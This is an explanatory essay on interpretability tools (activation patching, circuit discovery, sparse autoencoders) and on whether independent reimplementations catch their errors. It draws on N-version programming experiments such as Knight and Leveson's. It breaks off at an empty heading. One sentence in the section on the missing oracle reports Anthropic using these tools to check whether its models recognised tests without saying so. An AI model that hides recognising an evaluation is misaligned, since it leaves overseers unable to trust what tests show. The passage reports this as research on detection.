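# Do independent reimplementations catch errors in interpretability tools?

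## What can go wrong in an interpretability tool?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Its tools are programs that take a trained network and some inputs and produce a claim about the network's inner workings, such as a score, a diagram or a list of concepts. Like any program, they can be wrong. An independent reimplementation is a second version of a tool that other people write from its published description, without the original code. If the two versions give different results, something is wrong with one of them or with the description. If the results match, it is harder to say what follows, and the answer depends on where the errors in these tools come from.

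The networks in question are mostly language models. A language model reads a text, cut up into words or word fragments called tokens, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Most current language models are transformers, which process the text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, small units that carry information from one position in the text to another. Each head adds its output to a running total that later layers read. The numbers that flow through the network on a given input are its activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody designs the mechanisms behind a network's abilities. The network learns them through a training process that developers design. To find out what it has learned, researchers break the network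 into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess.

### Patching, circuits and sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to find out what part of a network does is ablation, which means removing or replacing that part's activity to see how the output changes. Activation patching is a more targeted form that takes the replacement from the same network's activity on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's output with the saved version. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that component carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English statements about a location, so components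 that deal only with the language or the type of statement don't affect the result. The tool takes a network, a pair of prompts and a component, and returns the size of the shift as a number. A full sweep returns one number for every component.

Circuit discovery looks for whole mechanisms, called circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a given task. Automatic Circuit Discovery, a widely used program, starts at the network's output and works backwards (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). It patches one connection at a time and deletes the connection if the output changes by less than a set threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit. In a much-studied example, the small language model GPT-2 small completes the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John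 gave a drink to" with "Mary". Circuit discovery takes the network and a collection of such sentences and produces a diagram of heads and connections. The published circuit for this task includes three "name-mover" heads, which help write the correct name to the output.

Researchers judge a circuit largely by its faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the behaviour of the full network. In a common test, they replace all activity outside the circuit with activity from an altered prompt and check whether the behaviour persists. It seldom persists in full. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour.

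A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to represent another network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It converts an activation vector h into a list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then uses z to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features. The features have no names, so a second program usually infers a description of each one from the texts that activate it most strongly. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", which would ideally activate features such as "animal" and "pet". In the tests of sparse autoencoders in *Would this change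 your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the tool returned the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with their descriptions.

### Errors in the code and errors in the description

Each of these tools has a specification and an implementation. The specification is the description from which a programmer writes the code, which is the implementation. For an interpretability method, the specification consists of the equations, the procedure and the stated purpose. The purpose is included because an equation can be wrong about a network only if it is meant to measure something.

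Take an invented tool, a head scorer, with this specification: "To find how much an attention head matters for a task, set its output to zero, run the network on prompts for that task, and report how far the margin between the right and the wrong answer falls." With M for the margin in logits, averaged over the prompts:

score(head) = M(intact network) − M(network with the head at zero)

If the margin is 3.0 with the head and 1.0 without it, the head scores 2.0. Real tools work in much the same way. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the method to 2019 work by Michel and colleagues, who tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT one by one and found that most contributed little. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies such a score to a particle-physics network with sixteen heads. The top two scored 1.49 and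 1.47, and one scored slightly below zero, meaning the network did a little better without it.

An **implementation error** means that the code does not do what the specification says. Suppose the head scorer sets each head to zero in turn but never restores the previous one. The first score is right, but the second measures the effect of removing two heads, and the tenth the effect of removing ten. The program runs without a warning and the numbers look reasonable, particularly to someone who expects later heads to matter more. Comparing the scores with those from a second programmer's implementation of the same specification would reveal the error unless both programmers had made the same mistake.

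A **specification gap** is a choice that the specification leaves open, or a passage that competent people can read in more than one way. For example, "Set its output to zero" doesn't specify whether to zero a head's output at every token or only at the last one, where the model makes its prediction. It also doesn't specify what later layers should receive. A programmer might subtract only the head's direct contribution to the final logits, or might delete the head's output from the running total, so that every later layer computes with altered numbers. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) specifies both choices. Its procedure zeroes the head's output at every token position before the head writes it to the running total, which also removes the head's effect on all later layers.

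Descriptions of patching also leave details open, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) stresses how sensitive the results are to such details. One is the direction of copying. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, spoiling one in a healthy run changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring one in a spoiled run brings the answer back. Two people who both "patch the head" can therefore reach opposite verdicts, as Heimersheim and Nanda show. Debugging will not help them, since both programs correctly implement the same description.

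In a **specification-level error**, the code follows a clear specification, but the result does not measure what the specification claims. For example, GPT-2 small has a margin of 2.57 logits on the Mary-and-John task, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three name-mover heads changes it by only 0.28. This low score makes the heads look unimportant because eight backup heads, which contribute little in the intact network, take over when the name-movers are ablated. Ablating the name-movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Backups do not always compensate this fully. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that they make up about 70 percent of the lost effect, which would leave an important head visible but with too low a score.

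Replacing a head's output with zero can also distort the result. The output may vary around an average that is far from zero, and later layers may depend on that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that setting a head to zero removes both the average and the part that varies with the input, whereas replacing its output with the average removes only the variation. Rai and colleagues warn that zeroing can also put the network in a state unlike any that occurred in training. Performance may then fall because of general disruption rather than the loss of what that head does.

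How much this matters depends on the network. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two replacements on individual units rather than heads. In five models, the performance drops from zeroing units and from setting them to their average activation correlated almost perfectly, at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where average activations are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541, so a check on only the other five models would have missed the problem.

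Whether the head scorer is wrong depends on what its makers say it measures. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes zeroing as "a clear test of necessity". *Thinking Sparks!* is more careful and treats a large drop only as evidence that the network needs those heads under complete removal. On that narrow reading the 0.28 is correct, because GPT-2 small can do most of the task without its name-movers. But most users probably want to know which heads the intact network relies on, and the 0.28 is a wrong answer to that question. A specification-level error is a mismatch between what a tool does and what it is meant to do. The tool's makers can fix it by changing either one, but nobody will find it by comparing the code with the equations.

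### What people mean by replication

Which of these errors a replication could expose depends on what the replicators keep the same. Describing what they did is safer than relying on the word "replication", because authors use the same terms for distinct concepts, as *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) notes. In the vocabulary of *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), rewriting a method's code and running it on the original data is "robust" work, but *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) classifies rewriting the code as "replicability".

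Rerunning the original code keeps the same description, the same code and usually the same data. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, sees little if any value in doing this on identical hardware, where it means only that "someone else pushes a button". Using a different computer with different supporting software adds some variation, but the head that the scorer never switches back on will stay off on every machine. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) makes the general point that rerunning the same code on the same data makes the same result more likely, but that the result may still be wrong.

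Porting a tool means translating its code into another programming language or library, and forking it means copying the code and modifying the copy. Both keep the same description and whatever original code the programmer carries over. A line-by-line port of the head scorer would probably keep the fault, though a careful translator might notice it. Two tools with different names and maintainers can therefore share a description and much of their code.

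Rebuilding from the description keeps only the specification the same, and perhaps the data. The programmer writes all the code from scratch and must decide alone whatever the description leaves open. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, calls this "independent reproducibility" and attempted it without looking at the authors' code, even where they had released it. The work is laborious, which may be why *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* finds so few studies of it.

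Testing the same claim by another method keeps only the claim the same. For the head scorer, that could mean patching in activity from a different prompt instead of zeros, or removing a head together with its suspected backups. Gundersen calls this corroboration and distinguishes it from reproduction. Repeating an experiment increases trust in its result, but only a different experiment adds evidence for the hypothesis behind it. A successful rebuild of the head scorer would therefore support the statement that this procedure gives the name-movers a low score, but it wouldn't show whether the name-movers matter.

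### The missing oracle

Programmers normally test a program against an oracle, a trusted source of correct outputs, which is a better check than a second program. For example, an accountant can work out a few payslips by hand to test a payroll program. There is no list of true importances for testing the head scorer, because the network learned its mechanisms and nobody wrote them down. Karvonen and colleagues observe that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, and that people need interpretability tools most where no other method can check the answer. In one of their examples, Anthropic reported using these tools to look for signs that its models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 recognised they were being tested but didn't say so.

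Even with complete information, explanations of a network's mechanisms may have no objective ground truth. Barez and colleagues list this as an open question, since several explanations can fit the same behaviour and the same experiments. Without a ground truth, two tools could disagree and both be defensible.

Researchers can partly check a tool in several ways. Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, then compared its predictions with what the model did. Access to sparse autoencoders, or to either of two other tools, did not improve the predictions. This test has definite answers, but a tool could describe a network's activations correctly and still not help predict its behaviour. Researchers can also try a tool on a network they built to have a known mechanism. Faithfulness scores are another option, but they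 rely on ablation and so can share its faults. Gong and colleagues show that a circuit can explain the intact network well but become incomplete under the ablation used to test it. Human judgement of whether an explanation sounds right is weaker still. *Pando* (2026) warns that evaluations without proper controls can reward plausible explanations that do not help predict behaviour.

Agreement is an attractive standard because checking it doesn't require knowing the truth. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability methods should consistently identify the same mechanisms across runs, because their findings may otherwise be noise. This requirement is sensible but limited. The particle-physics scores above are more credible because the ranking of heads was stable across five separately trained networks, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training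 run.

A tool can also be wrong without being noisy. Suppose ten teams each build the head scorer from the same sentence, read it the same way, make no coding errors, and apply it to the three name-movers of GPT-2 small as a group. All ten will agree that the heads are worth about 0.28 logits out of 2.57. Software engineers have long experience with N-version programming, which relies on agreement in the same way. Several teams write the same program separately, and the majority output counts as correct.

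## What happened when programmers wrote the same program separately?

Computer scientists proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s, and within a decade engineers were using it in safety-critical systems. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the lights red whenever the programs' outputs differed.

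Supporters also saw a way to test programs without an oracle. If two separately written programs seldom contain the same fault, testers can run both on a huge number of inputs and count every matching output as correct, without working out the right answers by hand. Two early experiments tested programs this way, so they could not have detected a fault that both programs shared.

The approach assumes that programs written independently also fail independently. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine doubted this because they suspected that people working alone still make the same mistakes in the hard parts of a problem. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the experiment they designed to test the assumption.

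### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote the same Pascal program, part of a simplified anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes, as points in a plane, and a set of parameters. It checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a group of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false outputs: a 15-by-15 table, a list of fifteen values and the launch decision.

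Researchers at the Research Triangle Institute had already used the same problem in a three-version study and had run into unexpected ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other but let them consult any reference book. Students emailed their questions, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. The students also had to use a supplied function that compared numbers to limited precision. In the earlier study, versions had appeared to fail only because they did the same arithmetic in a different order.

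Each student received fifteen worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program. A common set would have removed the same faults from every version and hidden the effect under study. All 27 programs passed and then ran on one million random inputs, which took fifteen computers several months in 1984. Because each input represented an unusual radar event, Knight and Leveson estimated that the million tests equaled about twenty years of operation.

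The standard for correct output was a 28th program from the earlier study, called the gold program. It had already run on several million test cases, and the Virginia group reviewed its code at length. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's.

Comparing the other versions with the gold program could not reveal a fault they all shared. Knight and Leveson thought such a fault very unlikely, and pointed out that extra shared faults would only have strengthened their conclusion. The results limit the possibility further, because six versions matched the gold program on all million inputs and must therefore have shared any mistake it made on them.

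### Ten times more shared failures than chance predicts

Each program was good on its own. Besides the six that never failed, seventeen were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, just under 1 percent. But the failures overlapped. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs.

| Versions failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
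|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Some overlap would occur by chance even if the failures were independent. To work out how much, let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which version i fails. With independent failures, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

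P₁ = P₀p₁/(1 − p₁) + P₀p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + P₀p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)

The probability of a coincident failure is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Because the failure rates are tiny, this is close to the sum of the products pᵢpⱼ over all pairs of versions. The published failure counts add up to 18,962 and their squares to about 104.2 million, so the pair products of the counts add up to (18,962² − 104.2 million)/2, or about 127.7 million. Dividing by the million tests gives 127.7 expected coincidences. The full formula gives 126.8, slightly less because the approximation counts an input more than once if three or more versions fail on it. A recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) also gives 127.

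The observed number was about ten times as large. Knight and Leveson expressed the gap as z, the number of standard deviations between the observed and the expected count:

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

K is the number of coincident failures observed (1,255), n is the number of tests (one million), and P is the probability of a coincident failure if the programs fail independently. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

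The effect is even clearer in individual pairs of programs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If the two had failed independently, they would have shared about 0.3 failures on average (323 × 936 / 1,000,000). Instead, version 20 failed on all 323 inputs that version 8 failed on. A common teacher or classroom cannot explain the pattern, because the two universities are on opposite sides of the United States and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

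Voting still helped, because no more than eight of the 27 versions ever failed together, so a vote among all of them would have been right every time. A realistic system, however, has three versions. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a vote among three. If failures were independent, the pair products above would imply a three-version rate of about 0.000001. Voting among three therefore removed more than nine failures in ten, but left roughly forty times as many as would be expected if failures were independent.

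### Shared mistakes without a faulty specification

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. They give two examples of ordinary slips that were each unique to one version. In one, a programmer used the wrong index, so a calculation used the y-coordinate of the wrong point. That version failed 1,297 times. In the other, one path through a function never assigned a result, so the function returned whatever was in memory.

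The shared faults were mostly more obscure. Several of the fifteen conditions require the program to compute angles and compare them. Four programmers compared the cosines of the angles instead. The two comparisons are equivalent with unlimited precision, but near 0 or 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes when the angle changes. The cosines of 0.1 and 0.2 degrees, for example, differ by less than 0.00001. A comparison with limited precision can therefore treat two different angles as equal. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made versions fail together only eight times.

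Another shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can test for this by measuring the angle at one point between the other two. The angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the others and zero if it lies at one end. More than one programmer checked for only one of these cases. As a result, one version failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The counts differ because the programmers made the same mistake in different algorithms.

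Both of these are implementation errors. Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine error to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and the missing case to a poor grasp of geometry. They also considered whether the specification might have caused the shared faults, but in their opinion, "none involve ambiguity, inconsistency, or deficiency in the specification."

Later writers have often been less sure. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) reports this only as something Knight and Leveson "claimed", though it acknowledges that they built on an earlier experiment and had the text independently reviewed. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same document to AI coding agents, and their *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) calls its angle conditions ambiguous. A programmer can measure either the angle inside a corner or the one outside it. The two are interchangeable in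 exact arithmetic, but the limited-precision comparison can give different results for them. According to Shape of Code, people often suggest the shared specification as a possible cause of common mistakes, but there is no known published study of the question.

The critics have a point about the angles. Two mathematically equivalent formulas gave different results because of rounding, and it is partly a matter of taste whether the programmer should have noticed or the specification should have said which one to use. But three points with an angle of zero lie on a line however the requirement is worded, so the programmers who left out that case got the geometry wrong. At least some of the shared faults therefore came from people who had a clear instruction and independently made the same mistake in carrying it out.

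Versions could also fail together without sharing a fault. According to Bishop, no single fault appeared in more than four of the 27 programs. Since eight programs failed on the same two inputs, at least two different faults must have caused these failures. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes several such cases. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, but others had made apparently different errors that failed on the same inputs, some of them in unrelated parts of the programs. Comparing two versions and finding no common mistake would therefore not have shown that they would fail on different inputs.

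### The dispute over method

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson published a sharp reply around 1990, after nearly five years of what they regarded as misrepresentation.

One objection was that the programmers were students doing a class project, whereas Avizienis's group had paid its students to work full-time over a summer. Knight and Leveson answered that all the university experiments used students, and that they could not see why a salary or two extra weeks would stop people making similar errors. One of their participants had more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience, and that person's program failed on some of the same inputs as the program of a student with no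 professional experience. This single case is weak evidence against the idea that experience makes failures independent.

The critics also called the programming process casual and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. Avizienis conjectured that with more discipline, the students would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that their average version failed on only 0.07 percent of inputs, compared with 27 percent in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though they conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. The students had tested their own programs before submitting them, and the 200 tests only checked whether a version was fit to take part. Knight and Leveson also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson of eight versions of another program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.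 They suggested that this makes some sense because testers may overlook the same cases as programmers.

The UCLA group had run its own experiment with six programs for landing an aircraft, and presented the result as contradicting Knight and Leveson's. Among the 82 faults that its testers removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson rightly replied that this counted faults, while their own result concerned failures. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so a small number of identical faults does not establish independence, and the UCLA papers did not report the failure rates needed to test it.

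Avizienis and Lyu thought the missile problem was too small to leave much room for diversity, since its specification ran to six pages and theirs to 64. Knight and Leveson said the missile specification was short because it left out every detail of how to solve the problem. The 64-page UCLA specification fixed the algorithms, variables and data structures, and the intermediate results that the programs had to compute and compare. Knight and Leveson considered the six UCLA programs "for all practical purposes, identical" in design. A long specification leaves fewer gaps for programmers to fill differently, but every version then shares more of the design, including any mistakes in it.

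Knight and Leveson showed that independence failed for one problem, and did not know whether the result would extend to others. They concluded that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming as if failures were independent, but they did not say that the method does not work. The missile problem may also exaggerate the effect. Bishop suggests that it may be close to a worst case, because its logic can hide a wrong intermediate result on most inputs and then expose it in several programs at once.

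### Faults that came from the specification

Bishop reviewed nine experiments and writes that, in most of the early work, the specification was the major cause of the faults that different versions shared.

In one experiment at KFK, the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, three teams wrote a program to shut down a reactor, each in a different programming language. The investigators found 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only 2 of the 12 specification faults, so 10 of the 18 remaining faults came from the specification. The specification was incomplete and ambiguous, so programmers had to guess what it meant. In ten cases, two of the three versions contained the same fault.

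The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) is a more extreme example. Teams of experienced programmers in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection system, with good quality control. When the investigators ran the three programs against each other, they found that every remaining fault came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements, and none from design or coding. Five faults appeared in only one version, because the teams had read the requirements differently, and two appeared in two versions.

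These numbers show that comparing programs can reveal errors that a majority vote would miss. If one team misreads an ambiguous sentence, its program disagrees with the other two and somebody investigates. If two teams misread it the same way, the programs still disagree, but a majority vote picks the wrong answer.

A later rerun of PODS supports this. The investigators compared the three programs on the same inputs and examined all three whenever their results differed, which revealed 31 of the 33 known faults. Similar comparisons found only 18 of 27 faults in the missile programs and 123 of 270 in another set of programs. Bishop partly attributes the lower rates to those two studies' rule that a fault counted as found only if a majority outvoted the faulty program. Even so, comparison found as many faults in the missile programs as other methods that took more labour.

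The rerun also turned up a problem with the oracle. The investigators had kept the final programs from the original project as "perfect" versions to test against. When they compared these with the newly corrected programs, they found that the perfect versions shared a fault. An incorrect acceptance test had caused it, and everyone had trusted the programs because they passed that test.

Nearly all of these specification faults were gaps. The experiments had little chance of detecting a mistaken requirement, because the investigators judged each program against the specification and would have counted a program that met a mistaken requirement as correct. Bishop acknowledges that N-version programming can reveal inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions by subjecting a specification to a good deal of independent scrutiny, but that the system stays vulnerable if the specified requirement is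 wrong.

### From NASA's twenty versions to Hong Kong's thirty-four

NASA sponsored a larger experiment in 1985. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports on twenty versions of an aerospace program that sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified. The program estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may be broken, so it has to determine which ones to use. The team included Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics. According to Knight and Leveson, it also concluded that the versions did not fail independently.

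The first specification for this program was poor. The coordinator had to deal with an average of 150 questions per team and kept issuing corrections while the teams were writing code. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults in the twenty versions. Seven of them, fewer than 12 percent, were correlated, but the most widespread appeared in fourteen versions. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. Only two were difficult to find, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

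After testing, the programs ran on 920,746 further inputs, and sometimes two to eight versions failed on the same input. It is unclear how much a vote among three versions would have helped. Bishop puts the average failure rate of a triple at a quarter of a single version's. The figures in Knight and Leveson's reply imply an improvement of about 30 times, and a later analysis gives 80 to 330 times. These estimates use different methods, and none should be quoted as the benefit of three versions. The benefit also varied widely between triples. In Bishop's account, 60 to 80 percent of the possible triples masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while a tenth cut the failure rate by no more than a fifth.

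Cai, Lyu and Vouk repeated the NASA experiment in Hong Kong and reported the later analysis in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005). In 2002, 34 teams of undergraduates wrote the same program, in C instead of Pascal, from a specification that others had corrected since the NASA experiment. The repeat therefore comes close to testing the effect of a better specification. Thirty of the 34 programs never failed on 100,000 random inputs. Two programs failed together on 57 of the inputs, and no input made more than two fail. All 57 cases involved the same badly organised program, whose team had typed in the expected answers for particular tests instead of computing them.

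Knight and Leveson's formula, applied to the published failure counts, gives about 62 coincidences if the programs failed independently, so the observed total was no higher than expected by chance. The match is partly luck, because one pair of programs failed together more often than expected (25 times, against about 8) and another pair less often (never, against about 17). With only four faulty programs, the total is weak evidence about programmers in general. The improvement also can't be credited to the specification alone, since Cai and colleagues mention better programming courses and a better-controlled procedure as well.

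Before acceptance testing, the Hong Kong teams had made many of the same mistakes as each other. Thirteen of them set the same display variable incorrectly. Some of their mistakes had also occurred in the American project. The program should keep only the lowest twelve bits of each sensor reading, but eleven NASA teams left this step out, and so did four Hong Kong teams working seventeen years later in another language. Cai and colleagues found five kinds of fault in both projects, and traced them to misread requirements, too little effort on some parts of the problem and gaps in the programmers' knowledge. The testers removed these faults, so the 57 coincidences do not include them.

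Two other experiments tried to prevent shared faults by managing the project more strictly. In the six-language experiment at UCLA, the coordinator broadcast every change to the specification and checked that each team had acted on it. Bishop reports only two shared specification faults out of 93 faults in total. Illegible text caused one, and a team's failure to respond to a change caused the other. The group revised its rules accordingly, and in the next experiment, by the University of Iowa and the company Rockwell, nobody found a specification fault after acceptance testing. The teams there asked an average of 11 questions each, against NASA's 150. Bishop's review compares the faults that versions shared:

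| Experiment | Versions | Similar faults | Most versions with the same fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 8 | 4 |
| NASA | 20 | 7 | 5 |
| UCLA | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Iowa/Rockwell | 12 | 2 | 2 |

The table makes the later experiments look slightly better than they were, because six or twelve programs have fewer chances to share a fault than 27. But the later programs also had fewer faults. After two rounds of acceptance testing, eleven of the twelve Iowa/Rockwell versions had no known faults, and the twelve together had about 0.05 faults per thousand lines of code, compared with about 3 in the missile programs. With so few faulty programs, a majority of any three is very likely to be right whether or not failures are independent. This supports writing a clear specification and testing thoroughly more than it supports the idea that separate programmers make different mistakes,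 because most of the programs had no mistakes left to compare. The criticism of the UCLA specification also applies here, because these teams shared more of their design from the start.

### Nine seismic packages and no right answer

In all these experiments, the investigators could check a program against a trusted version or a worked-out answer. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts studied software whose output nobody could check this way. Oil companies look for oil and gas by recording sound waves reflected from rock layers, then putting the recordings through about thirty mathematical operations in sequence to produce a picture of the ground below. No one has a correct picture to compare it with. The companies that write the software compete with each other and keep their code secret, but they implement many of the same published algorithms, so they had unintentionally produced independent implementations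 that could be compared.

*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes how the two researchers persuaded the makers of nine packages to process the same data. Each package was in regular commercial use and had about 750,000 lines of code, of which the experiment ran perhaps 150,000. A 46-page document specified the order of the operations and the value of every user setting. Fourteen operations with unambiguous published definitions formed the main sequence, and the researchers compared the outputs after each one. They placed twenty more on side branches; the companies used the same names for these but defined them somewhat differently.

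After the first step, which only reads the data and converts its format, the packages agreed to within 0.001 percent, or about six significant figures. Even this step exposed two subtle errors, which the developers confirmed. By the end of the sequence, the packages agreed to only about one significant figure. Disagreement grew by about 1 percent for every 4,000 lines of code, according to the abstract of the original 1994 paper, reproduced in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (Wilson, 2021). Running one package on different computers still gave agreement to four figures, so most of the loss came from the software.

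Some of the causes were easy to recognise. Throughout the data, whole traces had shifted by one or two time steps, which usually means that a program started counting at the wrong element of a list. Hatton corrected for these shifts before measuring the disagreement, which would otherwise have been larger. Several times the researchers reported a discrepancy to the developers of a package. Each time, the developers found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. All of these faults had been in the packages for some time, although each company had a written testing policy.

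The twenty less precisely defined operations produced two to seven times as much disagreement as the fourteen in the main sequence, so the experiment detected both coding errors and differences in definition. Only someone with access to the code could tell which had caused a discrepancy, because the two could not be distinguished by its size.

No single package accounted for the disagreement. One was consistently poor, but others were good at one stage and the furthest from the rest at another. The results also fell into distinct clusters instead of scattering evenly around a middle value. Wilson takes this as a sign that programmers working on different packages make similar mistakes. That may well be true, but packages that share a legitimate method of calculation would also form clusters. Either way, the largest cluster might not be the correct one, so a majority vote among the nine packages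 would have been hard to justify.

The final pictures differed enough that geoscientists could interpret the same rock in different, equally legitimate ways, which could lead a company to drill a $20 million well in the wrong place. Hatton nevertheless recommends that scientists check important results with at least one independent implementation. He calls this a considerable step in the right direction, but cites Knight and Leveson's experiment as a warning that there may still be problems when the implementations agree.

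## Why do separately written programs fail together?

Programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to get right than others. Eckhardt and Lee modeled this mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), a year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment, and showed that failures can be dependent even when programmers work in isolation.

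### Some inputs are harder than others

Many people could write a program from the same specification, and θ(x) is the share of them whose programs would fail on input x. This is also the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on x. E[θ], the average of θ over random inputs, weighted by how likely each input is to occur, is the failure rate of a typical version.

Now choose two programmers at random. On a fixed input x, each program fails with probability θ(x). Because the programmers work separately, both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

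P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The last step follows from the definition of variance. Multiplying the two failure rates, as if the failures were independent, gives E[θ]². The variance is never negative, so two versions fail together at least that often. They fail independently only if θ is the same for every input, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Running two separately written programs on the same input has been compared to tossing two similar coins under the same condition. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one tail makes it more likely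 that the 0.6 condition holds, and therefore that the other coin also shows tails. In the same way, a failure in one program is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

The effect can be much larger than in the coin example. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, imagine a program with only five possible inputs. One of them occurs 99 percent of the time, and every programmer handles it correctly. The other four are rare:

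| Input | How often it occurs | Share of versions that fail (θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 |

A typical version fails 0.58 percent of the time. If versions failed independently, two would fail together 0.0034 percent of the time, but they actually fail together 0.37 percent of the time, about 110 times as often. When one version fails, the other has a 64 percent chance (0.37/0.58) of failing too.

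Difficulty matters even when it is less concentrated than this. Eckhardt and Lee had no real data on how often programmers fail on each input, so they made up a distribution in which nobody fails on 99 percent of inputs and only one programmer in ten fails on the very hardest. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions reduces it about a hundredfold, but would reduce it more than a hundred thousandfold if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

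The model gives a reason to expect dependent failures. Anyone who claims that two versions fail independently is also claiming that no input is harder than any other. However, the model describes averages over all the pairs of programs that people might write. A particular pair could fail on completely different inputs, and Eckhardt and Lee point out that this would not refute the model, just as two heads in two tosses do not show that a coin is biased. Nor can anyone use the model to predict the reliability of a new pair, because estimating θ for even one input would take a large number of separately written programs.

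### Two ways of working

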